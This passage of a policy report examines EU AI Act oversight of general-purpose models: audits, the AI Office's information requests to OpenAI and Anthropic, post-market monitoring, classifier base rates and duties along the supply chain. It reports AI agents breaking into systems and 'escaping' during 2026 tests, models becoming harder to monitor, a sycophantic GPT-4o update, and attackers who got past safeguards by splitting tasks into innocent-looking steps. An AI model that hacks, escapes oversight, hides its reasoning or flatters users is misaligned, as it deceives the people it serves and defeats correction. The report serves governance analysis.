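The outside reviews published in the following months don't show whether the companies have kept their pledges. METR and Redwood Research's findings at OpenAI came from a pilot review earlier in the year, and METR's review of Anthropic assessed the risk as of 15 July. Both reviews show that such access can produce findings the companies had not volunteered. It remains uncertain whether outsiders will have this access permanently, including during a dispute over a release, because the pledges don't compel companies to maintain it.

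### Audits of the company

An auditor needs a written standard to compare the company's conduct with. If the San Francisco company's framework says that it will test its filter every three months and delay a release if the filter stops fewer than 95% of dangerous requests, an auditor can find the dates of the tests, recalculate the rate and see what the company did when the rate was below 95%. But an auditor wouldn't necessarily object to the 95% threshold itself, because a compliance audit only checks whether the company followed its own policy.

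The Code expects companies to use external auditors only "as appropriate". It calls for regular independent security reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate, which leaves the company to judge its own expertise. A company that overestimates its security team may therefore not order a review it needs.

Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, a year after the rest of its law takes effect. The audits will make it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it. But they also give companies more reason to promise less, since vague commitments make an audit easy to pass. The audits would be more useful if auditors also had to report which commitments were too vague to check.

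California has started by regulating auditors through AB 1405 and SB 813, neither of which requires developers to hire one. There is a case for regulating auditors first, because a state that required audits before it could tell competent auditors from incompetent ones would mostly create a market for cheap certificates. But while audits are voluntary, the developers who choose them will probably be those with the least to hide.

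The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for an external auditor and a board committee, similar to the Code's combination of assurance and oversight. But a signatory that appointed a friendly auditor, or none at all, would break its commitment without breaking the law. If the accord proves useful, it will probably be because legislators or courts later treat its terms as the minimum expected of a careful company.

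Under all these arrangements the company normally pays its auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client. Having the board's committee, rather than the executives whose work is under review, choose the auditor would reduce the problem. A public body that assigned auditors and charged companies a fee would reduce it further.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is the only outside body in the EU that can force a provider of a general-purpose model to answer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice and says that the Commission may use formal powers if they are not enough.

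The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. A provider that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as for other breaches of the Act. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request before fining it.

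If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can request access to the model and evaluate it under Article 92. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider for the underlying breach.

Suppose the AI Office doubts the San Francisco company's figure of 97% for its filter. It would first ask for the test records. If these didn't resolve the doubt, its own testers could attack the filter. If they found that it stopped only 91%, the Commission could require a better one. It could also restrict the model until the company had repaired the filter. A restriction would probably worry the company more than the fine, because the company would know the size of the fine but not how much revenue it would lose while the market was closed to it.

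A case can also start with a complaint from a downstream company. Under Article 89, the Dublin company from the earlier example may complain to the AI Office that the San Francisco company has infringed the Act, for instance by withholding technical documentation. The complaint does not by itself establish an infringement, but as Mondaq points out, it can supply the facts for an inquiry.

These powers replaced a reliance on companies' voluntary cooperation. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to a similar offer for its Mythos model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that only the British AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, but companies could still choose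 which officials saw their models and when.

### The first requests

On 31 July 2026, two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about break-ins by the companies' agents before announcing the incidents. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes one official, who left open whether a more formal step would follow.

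The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in the last full week of August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but that can't be right, because both Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had reported them on 26 August. Euractiv cited Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Other accounts, such as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), give the date as 1 September, which is when the Commission spoke publicly about the requests.

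One set of requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and the summaries of training data that many of them had not published. The other set concerned safety and went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name. The Commission asked how they protected their models against theft, how much access they gave external evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored a model after release. Virkkunen said some providers had not received the safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

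Reports about a second round of requests are harder to reconcile. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the summer's incidents. But the subjects Virkkunen listed then were security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same as in August. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the questions about the incidents to October, citing unnamed people.

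The Commission probably sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific further questions on 6 November. During the Web Summit in Lisbon, Virkkunen told four journalists that it had sent them the previous Friday. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports her saying that the companies had answered the earlier request and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. So the press probably learned in October that the two companies had received the August request, although the Commission may have approached them separately that month.

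The November questions were narrower. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, but no other account confirms this date.

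In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. At that point it had therefore used only the first of its powers, and had not announced a model evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

Legal doubts and political pressure could hold back enforcement of the Act. Some lawyers doubt that it applies to models still in testing, as the models in these incidents were. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. President Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

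### How much depends on the company's word

The most persistent criticism of the EU's rules is that the company supplies most of the evidence about itself. It runs the tests, selects the external evaluators, decides that the risk is acceptable and writes the report. In November 2026, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders, backed by researchers including Stuart Russell. In Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with its full powers, up to removing a model from the market.

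The summer's incidents support them. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still lacked the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can't report something it hasn't noticed, even if the threat of fines can discourage it from lying.

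Even an honest report may be hard to check from the documents. Suppose the San Francisco company's Model Report contains the minimum five random samples from the test of its filter, each showing one attack. If the filter stops 97% of attacks, the chance that it stopped all five is 0.97^5, or about 86%. If it stops only 93%, the chance is still 0.93^5, or about 70%. An official can use five samples to see what the test was like, but not to judge reliably whether the filter meets the 95% requirement.

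The AI Office may ask for many more samples. A filter that stops 97% of attacks should fail about 6 times in 200, and would fail 14 or more times by chance well under 1% of the time. Fourteen failures would therefore be strong evidence against the company's figure. But this works only if the samples are random and the test was fair. To check that, the AI Office would have to run its own test or rely on an evaluator it trusts.

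That takes people, and 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office*. They have to read reports from every provider of models with systemic risk and investigate incidents. The shortage extends beyond Brussels. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compared 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation or in verifying compliance.

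Providers object that more outside checking would be expensive and could spread confidential information, and that AI audits lack settled standards.

Expense is the weakest objection to external evaluation for the largest companies, whose revenue is many times the cost of any evaluation. Time is a stronger objection, since a month of testing for each new model is a real delay in this market. Smaller providers also have less money and staff to spare. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies ask the AI Office for support with external evaluation, which seems better than exempting them.

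Confidentiality deserves more weight, because a version of the model without safeguards could be misused, and every additional person with access could leak it. The Code therefore lets the company vet people and provide access on its own premises or hardware. These precautions can protect the model without hiding the results, so security does not justify stopping an evaluator from publishing a failure rate.

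The point about standards is the strongest. Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules, so two of them should reach similar conclusions about the same books. Two AI auditors could easily disagree about whether a test was "state-of-the-art" or a safeguard "appropriate", and a company could choose the more lenient one. But auditors can already check many of the commitments in a framework without such judgements, such as whether a test took place on time, whether the filter met the stated rate, and whether an objection reached the board. Audits could start with these facts while standards for the harder questions develop, and disputes would help to show what the standards need to settle.

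## Post-market monitoring: watching a model after release

In post-market monitoring, a provider keeps collecting evidence about a model after release to check whether its judgement of the risk still holds. Suppose the San Francisco company has released its model, relying on a test in which its filter stopped 97% of dangerous biology requests. That figure covers only the tricks for getting past the filter that the testers knew in February. If somebody posts a better trick in June, the company will learn of it only by continuing to look for new ones.

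Testers choose what to ask a model in an evaluation before release, while monitoring covers what people do with it afterwards. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that tests before release can't fully predict a model's effects, partly because people combine models with other tools, which can extend the models' abilities in unpredictable ways.

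Monitoring also differs from market surveillance, in which public authorities check whether products on the market comply with the law. The AI Office supervises model providers and the AI systems those providers build on their own models, while national authorities supervise most other systems, as Mondaq explains. Authorities depend partly on tips. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a public complaints form and an anonymous inbox for whistleblowers, both run by the AI Office. The form doesn't cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, so the public can't use it to report a provider for failing to monitor its model.

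After the hacking incidents of July 2026, an official quoted in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* said the incidents highlighted the importance of "necessary monitoring activities by the developers". A few weeks later, in its August requests for information, the Commission asked some providers about their monitoring.

### The monitoring plan for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most explicit monitoring rules are in Article 72, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The Dublin company's app would probably count as high-risk because it suggests diagnoses. The Act defines post-market monitoring as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from a system's use in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*).

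The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The provider works from a written plan that is part of the technical documentation. If medical-device law already requires the Dublin company to have such a plan, it can add the AI elements to that plan.

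According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission proposed in 2025 to stop prescribing a harmonised plan. The final amendment instead requires the Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

Accounts differ on when the duty begins. Digital Policy Alert says that Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* gives later start dates for the rules on high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Both could be right if the amendments postponed the requirements but not the monitoring, though providers would then have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

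The San Francisco company does not have to write an Article 72 plan for its model. Under the Code, it checks the model against its own criteria for acceptable risk, while the Dublin company checks its app against requirements that the legislature wrote.

### From a device with one purpose to a model with many

Monitoring after sale is an old idea in product safety. The maker of an infusion pump knows that the pump must deliver a set dose at a set rate, and roughly how many of the pumps hospitals use. A pump that delivers twice the set dose has plainly failed, and engineers can usually examine it.

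A general-purpose model is hard to monitor after release. The same answer about a virus may be right for a vaccine researcher and dangerous for someone else, so the provider often can't recognise a failure from the output alone. The provider may not know how many people use the model through other companies' apps. The product also changes when the provider updates it or a customer connects it to a new tool. Any harm may occur weeks after the model is used, in a place with no visible link to it.

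Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without such a list, a provider has little idea what to look for when monitoring a released model.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares monitoring with how hospitals already check the quality of imaging equipment and review doctors' work. The comparison with reviewing doctors suits a general-purpose model better, because doctors also handle cases that nobody listed in advance, and reviewers judge a sample of their work instead of measuring one quantity.

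Monitoring has an encouraging but mixed record in other industries. Stein and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration combines population data on medicines with doctors' observations, and can require new warnings or remove a drug. Accident monitoring and investigation have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. In health care, incident reporting works best when standard corrective actions follow. So collecting data seems to help mainly where somebody has the means and the duty to act on it.

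### What Measure 3.5 requires

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company to gather information through monitoring about whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. The company must also use its best efforts to gather information for its forecasts of when it will reach the next risk tier.

To do this, it collects evidence about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what tools and access it has, and what effects it causes. The Code lists eleven example methods, which fall into four groups:

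| Where the evidence comes from | Methods in the Code | What the San Francisco company might learn |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the model or feel its effects | User feedback; reporting channels, which may be anonymous; incident forms; frequent dialogue with affected groups | A hospital has noticed invented drug interactions |
| People who test it | Bug bounties; community evaluations and public leaderboards; joint research with academics, regulators and others | A student has found a way past the biology filter |
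| Public traces | Searches of software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Criminals are sharing prompts for writing malware |
| The company's own records | Privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs; records of breaches of use restrictions; monitoring of what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | A customer has connected the model to laboratory equipment |

A signatory must "take into account" these eleven methods but doesn't have to use them all. The monitoring must still be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for its purpose. A company that only collected star ratings would not meet this standard, because the ratings wouldn't reveal that the filter had stopped working. The Code sets no minimum sample, detection rate or frequency of review, so a provider and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about how much monitoring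 is enough.

The last method in the table requires the provider to understand the model's written reasoning. The Commission's November question about models that are harder to monitor is important because, if that reasoning became unreadable, the provider would lose a source of evidence that nobody else could replace.

A company that also runs its own products on the model must monitor the model as part of those products. If the San Francisco company offers a chatbot, it must monitor more than the bare model, because the chatbot may remember earlier conversations, search the web or run code. The company already holds the chatbot's records, so it can trace a problem from the first question to the last answer. It can't do that for the Dublin app unless the Dublin company shares its data. The Code also requires the provider to give outside evaluators access so they can help with monitoring.

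Under Measure 1.2, the company uses monitoring results to decide whether to widen or fully repeat its risk assessment, and to adjust its safeguards. Measure 7.6 requires a new Model Report if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for instance because people now use the model in materially different ways. The company must also normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

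In the earlier example, the company's reasons no longer hold if a published trick gets more than 5% of dangerous requests past the filter. The company can find the trick by searching public forums, but to measure its success rate, it has to repeat its filter test with the trick included. If 9% of requests now get through, the condition is met and the company must update its report, even if nobody has yet used the trick to cause harm.

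### Three kinds of evidence, in different hands

Stein and colleagues sort the evidence into three kinds. Integration and usage data cover which companies build on a model, in which industries and countries, and how heavily. Application data cover what users do inside a particular product. Impact and incident data cover the effects on people and society, including near misses.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can reveal | Main gap |
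|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | Model hosts, including providers that host their own models | Heavy reliance on one model in hospitals or power grids | Says little about what users ask or what happens to them |
| Application use | Developers of apps | Use for an unplanned purpose, such as therapy; access to risky tools | Often confidential, and split among many firms |
| Impacts and incidents | Deployers, affected people, authorities, researchers and the press | Injuries, discrimination, lost jobs | Often unclear whether the model was the cause |

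The host is the company whose computers run the model, and it is not always the provider. Mistral's model Mistral Large, for example, has run on Microsoft's servers. According to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), the provider and the host in such cases may need data-sharing agreements and joint technical systems before anyone can monitor use or intervene.

Each kind of evidence can mislead without the others. Suppose the hospital in Vienna finds 12 dangerously wrong summaries in May. The error rate is 1 in 50,000 if the app wrote 600,000 summaries that month but 1 in 500 if it wrote 6,000, and only the Dublin company knows how many it wrote. If the errors began on 10 May, the San Francisco company may be the only one that knows it updated the model on 9 May. Stein and colleagues therefore call for "interconnected" monitoring, which links these records to each other and to decisions about safeguards.

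In practice the records are mostly separate. In health care, developers track the product's stability and any drift in its results, while hospitals track its effect on clinical work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations. The Code leaves part of this gap open, because a provider must document how its model fits into AI systems only as far as the provider is aware.

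The public sees even less. Ziosi and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have published high-level anonymised usage statistics, but that disclosure remains limited overall. Public incident databases rely on voluntary contributions and use different formats. Nobody can calculate the rate of a harm from them, because they don't include every harm or record how much the models are used.

### How providers analyse use and look for misuse

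A provider that hosts its own model may have millions of conversations on its servers. Its staff can't read them all, and users don't expect them to. Anthropic's approach, described in December 2024, is a system called Clio. One of the company's models summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. The system discards groups with too few users, so analysts can see a group titled "help with tax forms" but not one about a single person's recognisable tax problem.

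Clio can also reveal misuse that no single conversation would show. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Each request looked harmless, but the pattern across them exposed the network. However, the protection for small groups can hide misuse, because the system may discard a case such as a lone user asking about a pathogen. Providers therefore also run classifiers, programs that score individual exchanges for signs of misuse, and let investigators examine suspicious accounts.

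Threat reports describe some of the results of this monitoring. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort money from them. In November it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. They broke the work into innocent-looking steps and told the model it was helping with defensive security tests. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and more than 16 million exchanges, to extract its models' abilities and train their own models.

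These reports show that monitoring catches serious misuse, but sometimes late, since the extortionist had already reached 17 victims. They can't show how much misuse providers miss, because a company can only report the cases it finds. A rise from five reported cases to ten could mean that misuse doubled or that investigators got better at finding it. Providers also choose which cases to publish. The reports would be much more informative if they included the number of accounts reviewed, the share of alarms that proved false and the time from first misuse to detection.

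### The base-rate problem

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are seriously harmful. A classifier that flags 99% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones would flag 99 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones each day.

- Harmful conversations flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
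- Harmless conversations flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the provider needs about 2,100 reviewers working eight hours a day to find 99 harmful conversations.

A second stage can greatly reduce the work. The provider might send every flagged conversation to a slower, more accurate model that would be too expensive to run on all 100 million. Suppose this model correctly identifies 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

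| | First stage alone | Second stage wrongly confirms 1% | Second stage wrongly confirms 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 99 | 94 | 94 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.1% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Human reviewers needed | 2,100 | 23 | 210 |

The last column is there because the 1% may be too optimistic. The harmless conversations that reach the second stage are those the first stage wrongly flagged, such as a virologist's questions about her own research. If both models wrongly flag the same people, the second stage helps much less. The second stage also misses five more harmful conversations in every 100, raising the total missed from one to six.

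The harm from false alarms depends on what the provider does with a flag. If it only declines to answer, it annoys a user in one conversation in a thousand, which may be tolerable for a small set of dangerous subjects. If it closed an account or called the police after every flag, it would do so to about 100,000 innocent people a day. It is therefore sensible for the provider to refuse automatically after the first stage, but to have a person review the flag before taking any serious step.

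The false alarms also make trends hard to see. Suppose harmful use doubles overnight. The first classifier would produce 99 more correct flags, but nobody would notice because the number of false flags varies by about 300 from day to day by chance. After the better second stage, the total number of flags would rise from about 1,094 to 1,188, which is nearly three times the chance variation of about 33. A provider that has to say whether its risk has changed therefore needs the second stage even if it could afford the 2,100 reviewers.

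Monitoring accounts instead of individual conversations can also reduce false alarms. If each user has ten conversations a day and the errors are independent, only about one innocent user in ten million will get three false flags in a day. A user with ten harmful conversations will almost certainly get at least three flags. But the errors aren't independent for the virologist, who asks similar questions all day. An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts.

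### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Deciding which evidence to believe is sometimes the hardest part of monitoring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that the company rolled out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged possible risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health.

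Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

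User feedback was also part of the cause. The update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which OpenAI believes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company admitted putting too much emphasis on short-term feedback. User feedback is the first method on the Code's list. It is useful evidence, but once a provider trains a model to earn good ratings, those ratings are no longer an independent check on it.

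After the release, users complained publicly about the flattery. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began fully withdrawing the update the next day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even if the figures looked good, add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight and try some updates on volunteers first. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) draws the lesson that a model's personality quirks should be tested like any other safety risk. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

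Three days is a quick response, and monitoring found what the tests had missed. But the conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI ran the model on servers it controlled and could restore an earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so if only one in 100,000 had complained, the company would have received 5,000 complaints. The flattery was also obvious enough for people to joke about. A subtler change might have lasted for months, because people may leave a conversation satisfied even when the model has encouraged them in a bad decision.

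### Models that the provider cannot observe

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. If the San Francisco company published its model's weights, who ran the model would determine whether anyone could observe its use. Stein and colleagues point out that a cloud company offering the model still receives usage data, as does an app developer that runs it on rented servers. But when people run it on their own machines, the hosts are small and scattered, and nobody can collect usage data at scale.

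The provider can still use the methods that don't need its own logs. It can search forums and malware, pay people who find flaws, and support research on modified copies of the model. These methods are better at showing what people can do with the model than how many people do it.

Watermarks and other traces could help link a harmful text or program to a particular model. Ziosi and colleagues count them among the tools of model forensics, but say researchers still need to work out how to fit them into monitoring and balance them against privacy. These traces are especially weak for open-weight models, because someone who controls the software can switch off a watermark it adds or rewrite the output with another model.

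A better remedy is to monitor before the weights are public. The Code's example safeguards include widening access gradually based on monitoring and not offering the weights for download at first. The San Francisco company could run the model on its own servers for six months, study how people use it and then decide whether to release the weights. Researchers and small firms would have to wait, and some of them want open weights so that no provider can watch them. Six months of monitoring also can't show what people will do once they remove the safeguards, so the company would have to remove them itself and test the result.

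### Privacy and zero data retention

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes their inputs and outputs as soon as the model has answered. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on this. The provider can still run a classifier while it handles the request, but afterwards it can't review the conversation or search it for newly discovered tricks, and it has little to give an investigator. In the base-rate example, the second stage would have to run before the data is deleted.

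The provider could keep only the conversations that its classifier flags. Most of those would be false alarms, so the hospital would lose confidentiality for harmless exchanges. The provider could instead record only that an account had triggered the classifier, which would reveal repeated misuse but not what happened. It could also make the customer responsible for monitoring, which protects the data but relies on the customer's diligence. Customer monitoring seems acceptable for ordinary office work. For a model that could help make a pathogen, it is easier to defend keeping the flagged conversations for a short period, with strict limits on who may read them.

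Privacy also limits outside research. Stein and colleagues suggest that users could donate conversations, or that providers could anonymise data before analysis. Donated conversations may not be representative, particularly because people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer. Anonymisation reduces this bias but removes some of the detail that would explain a harm.

### Harms that build up slowly

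Some harms build up without any single event to report. Users might gradually lose a skill, come to depend on a chatbot for company, or all receive the same slanted advice. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time will miss these harms, because each conversation may be acceptable on its own.

Researchers can follow people over time instead. In early 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study of nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of conversation but let them decide how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Four weeks is also short for a harm that might take years to develop, and by the time a longer study ended, the provider would probably have replaced the model.

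To detect harms across a whole society, Stein and colleagues want governments to collect figures from companies and compare them with surveys and economic data. A statistics office could ask companies that host models how much each industry and region uses them, then see whether employment or errors change where use grows fastest. This could reveal effects that no provider would find in its own logs, though the office would still have to rule out other causes.

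Companies object that publishing usage figures by industry or region would show competitors where the market has gaps. Publishing totals for whole industries, without naming companies, would address much of this objection. Keeping the figures entirely secret is also risky, as Stein and colleagues report that confidential monitoring in other sectors has produced conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. Voluntary requests for data cost less and are more flexible than legal ones, but the companies with the most to hide can decline them. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 offers a model for legal requests, since it lets the national statistics office require businesses to submit specified data. A government that used such a power for AI would also have to pay analysts to examine the data.

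## Cooperation with companies downstream

If the hospital in Vienna finds a dangerous error in a patient summary, the fault may lie in the San Francisco company's model, the Lyon firm's fine-tuning, the Dublin company's app or the hospital's own records. Each organization knows only its own part of the system, so none is likely to find the cause alone.

Harm can arise even when every company has done its job. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital that links AI systems from different vendors. One estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second uses that estimate to suggest a dose of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarms after the operation, with less sensitive alarms for low-risk patients. The first vendor then retrains its system on newer data, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the other vendors tested their systems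 with the old estimates, so the alarms may now miss patients who are getting worse. To prevent this, the first vendor would have to know who uses its estimates, and the others would have to know that the estimates had changed.

### What each company can see and change

| Role | In the example | What it usually sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | San Francisco company | Training data, test results, use of its own service | The model, its safeguards and who has access |
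| Host | Cloud company | Which customers run the model, and how heavily | Access to the copies on its servers |
| Downstream modifier | Lyon firm | Its own training data, and how the model behaves before and after | The model's behaviour, including its refusals |
| Downstream provider | Dublin company | The app's design and what users do in it | The instructions, tools and checks around the model |
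| Deployer | Vienna hospital | Patients, staff and results | Who uses the app, and how far they rely on it |

One company can have several of these roles. If the Lyon firm also sold an app built on its fine-tuned model, it would be a downstream provider as well as a modifier.

Companies that host models have the least defined position. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider, so the repository's operator doesn't take over the provider's duties. The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the AI Act barely addresses hosting platforms, although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. The company running a repository may be the only one that knows how many people have downloaded a dangerous copy of a model.

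### What the provider must tell downstream firms

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act gives the Dublin company a right to documentation about the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the San Francisco company must offer it without waiting for a request. The documentation covers:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the acceptable use policy;
- its architecture, parameters, and the form of its inputs and outputs;
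- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to build it into a product;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider selected and prepared it.

The Code's Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form for recording this information. Signatories also commit to respond within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, when a downstream provider makes a justified request for more information.

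The Commission's list does not include test results, which the provider must document for the authorities. Suppose the San Francisco company knows that its model invents a drug interaction in 1 of every 200 medical summaries. The Dublin company could argue that this is one of the limits the provider must explain, and it would probably be right. A warning that the model "may produce inaccurate medical information" would be nearly useless to the Dublin company, which couldn't tell from it whether a doctor must check every summary or only a few.

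The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life, which helps the Dublin company learn that a new version exists. But Article 53 sets no notice period for changing or withdrawing a model, so the company might learn of a change only after it has happened. The company should therefore negotiate a notice period and the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

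Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from Article 53(1)(b), so downstream firms get less information from them. To qualify, however, a provider must publish information on the model's use, which the European Commission interprets as including the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means for building it into a system.

A complaint to the AI Office under Article 89 must identify the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, and explain which provision the complainant thinks the provider has infringed and why. If the Dublin company never got proper documentation, it could attach its requests and the vague answers it received. Only downstream providers can complain under this article, so the hospital can't, and neither can the Lyon firm if it sells a fine-tuned model but no AI system. Even the Dublin company may hesitate to complain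 about a supplier that its product depends on.

### What downstream firms must tell the provider

The legal basis for sharing information is much weaker in the other direction, from downstream companies to the original provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act doesn't oblige downstream modifiers to tell the original provider anything. Recital 114 mentions cooperation along the value chain, and the Code's safety chapter recognises the importance of involving licensees, modifiers and downstream providers, but neither obliges those firms to respond.

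| Information | From and to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limits, integration, training data | Provider to downstream provider | Legal duty |
| Usage limits | Provider to downstream provider | Legal duty to state them; contract makes them binding |
| A new version of the model | Provider to downstream provider | Legal duty to update the documentation; advance notice by contract |
| Withdrawal of the model | Provider to downstream provider | Contract |
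| Serious incidents with a high-risk app | Deployer to downstream provider and authorities | Legal duty once the high-risk rules apply |
| The same incidents | Downstream provider to model provider | Contract |
| Details of a fine-tune | Modifier to provider | Contract |
| Signs of misuse, and data on where and how firms use the model | Downstream firms and hosts to provider | Contract or goodwill; the Code only recognises that involving them matters |

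The provider has to fill the gaps through its contracts. Orrick advises providers to require prompt reports of any fine-tuning, enough documentation to satisfy the Act, and a right to audit the customer. It also suggests limiting the kinds of modification allowed and requiring the customer to reimburse the provider for updating its official documents and to compensate it if the customer's breach leads to a fine.

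This is advice to providers from their own lawyers, so it doesn't show what customers accept. A large hospital group could probably strike out the audit clause, while the Lyon firm might have to sign whatever it receives. The list also protects the provider's money better than it detects danger. A compensation clause takes effect only after a fine, so it would do less for patients than a clause requiring the Dublin company to report, within two days, any case in which the app suggested a dangerous dose.

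Providers already use their terms to influence how customers design products. If the Dublin company used an Anthropic model, Anthropic's rule on human authority over high-risk recommendations would require the company to build its app so that a doctor could reject a suggested diagnosis. The provider often can't see whether a customer has complied, particularly when the customer's own software decides what the doctor sees. Usually it can only ask for evidence and end the contract if the answer is unsatisfactory.

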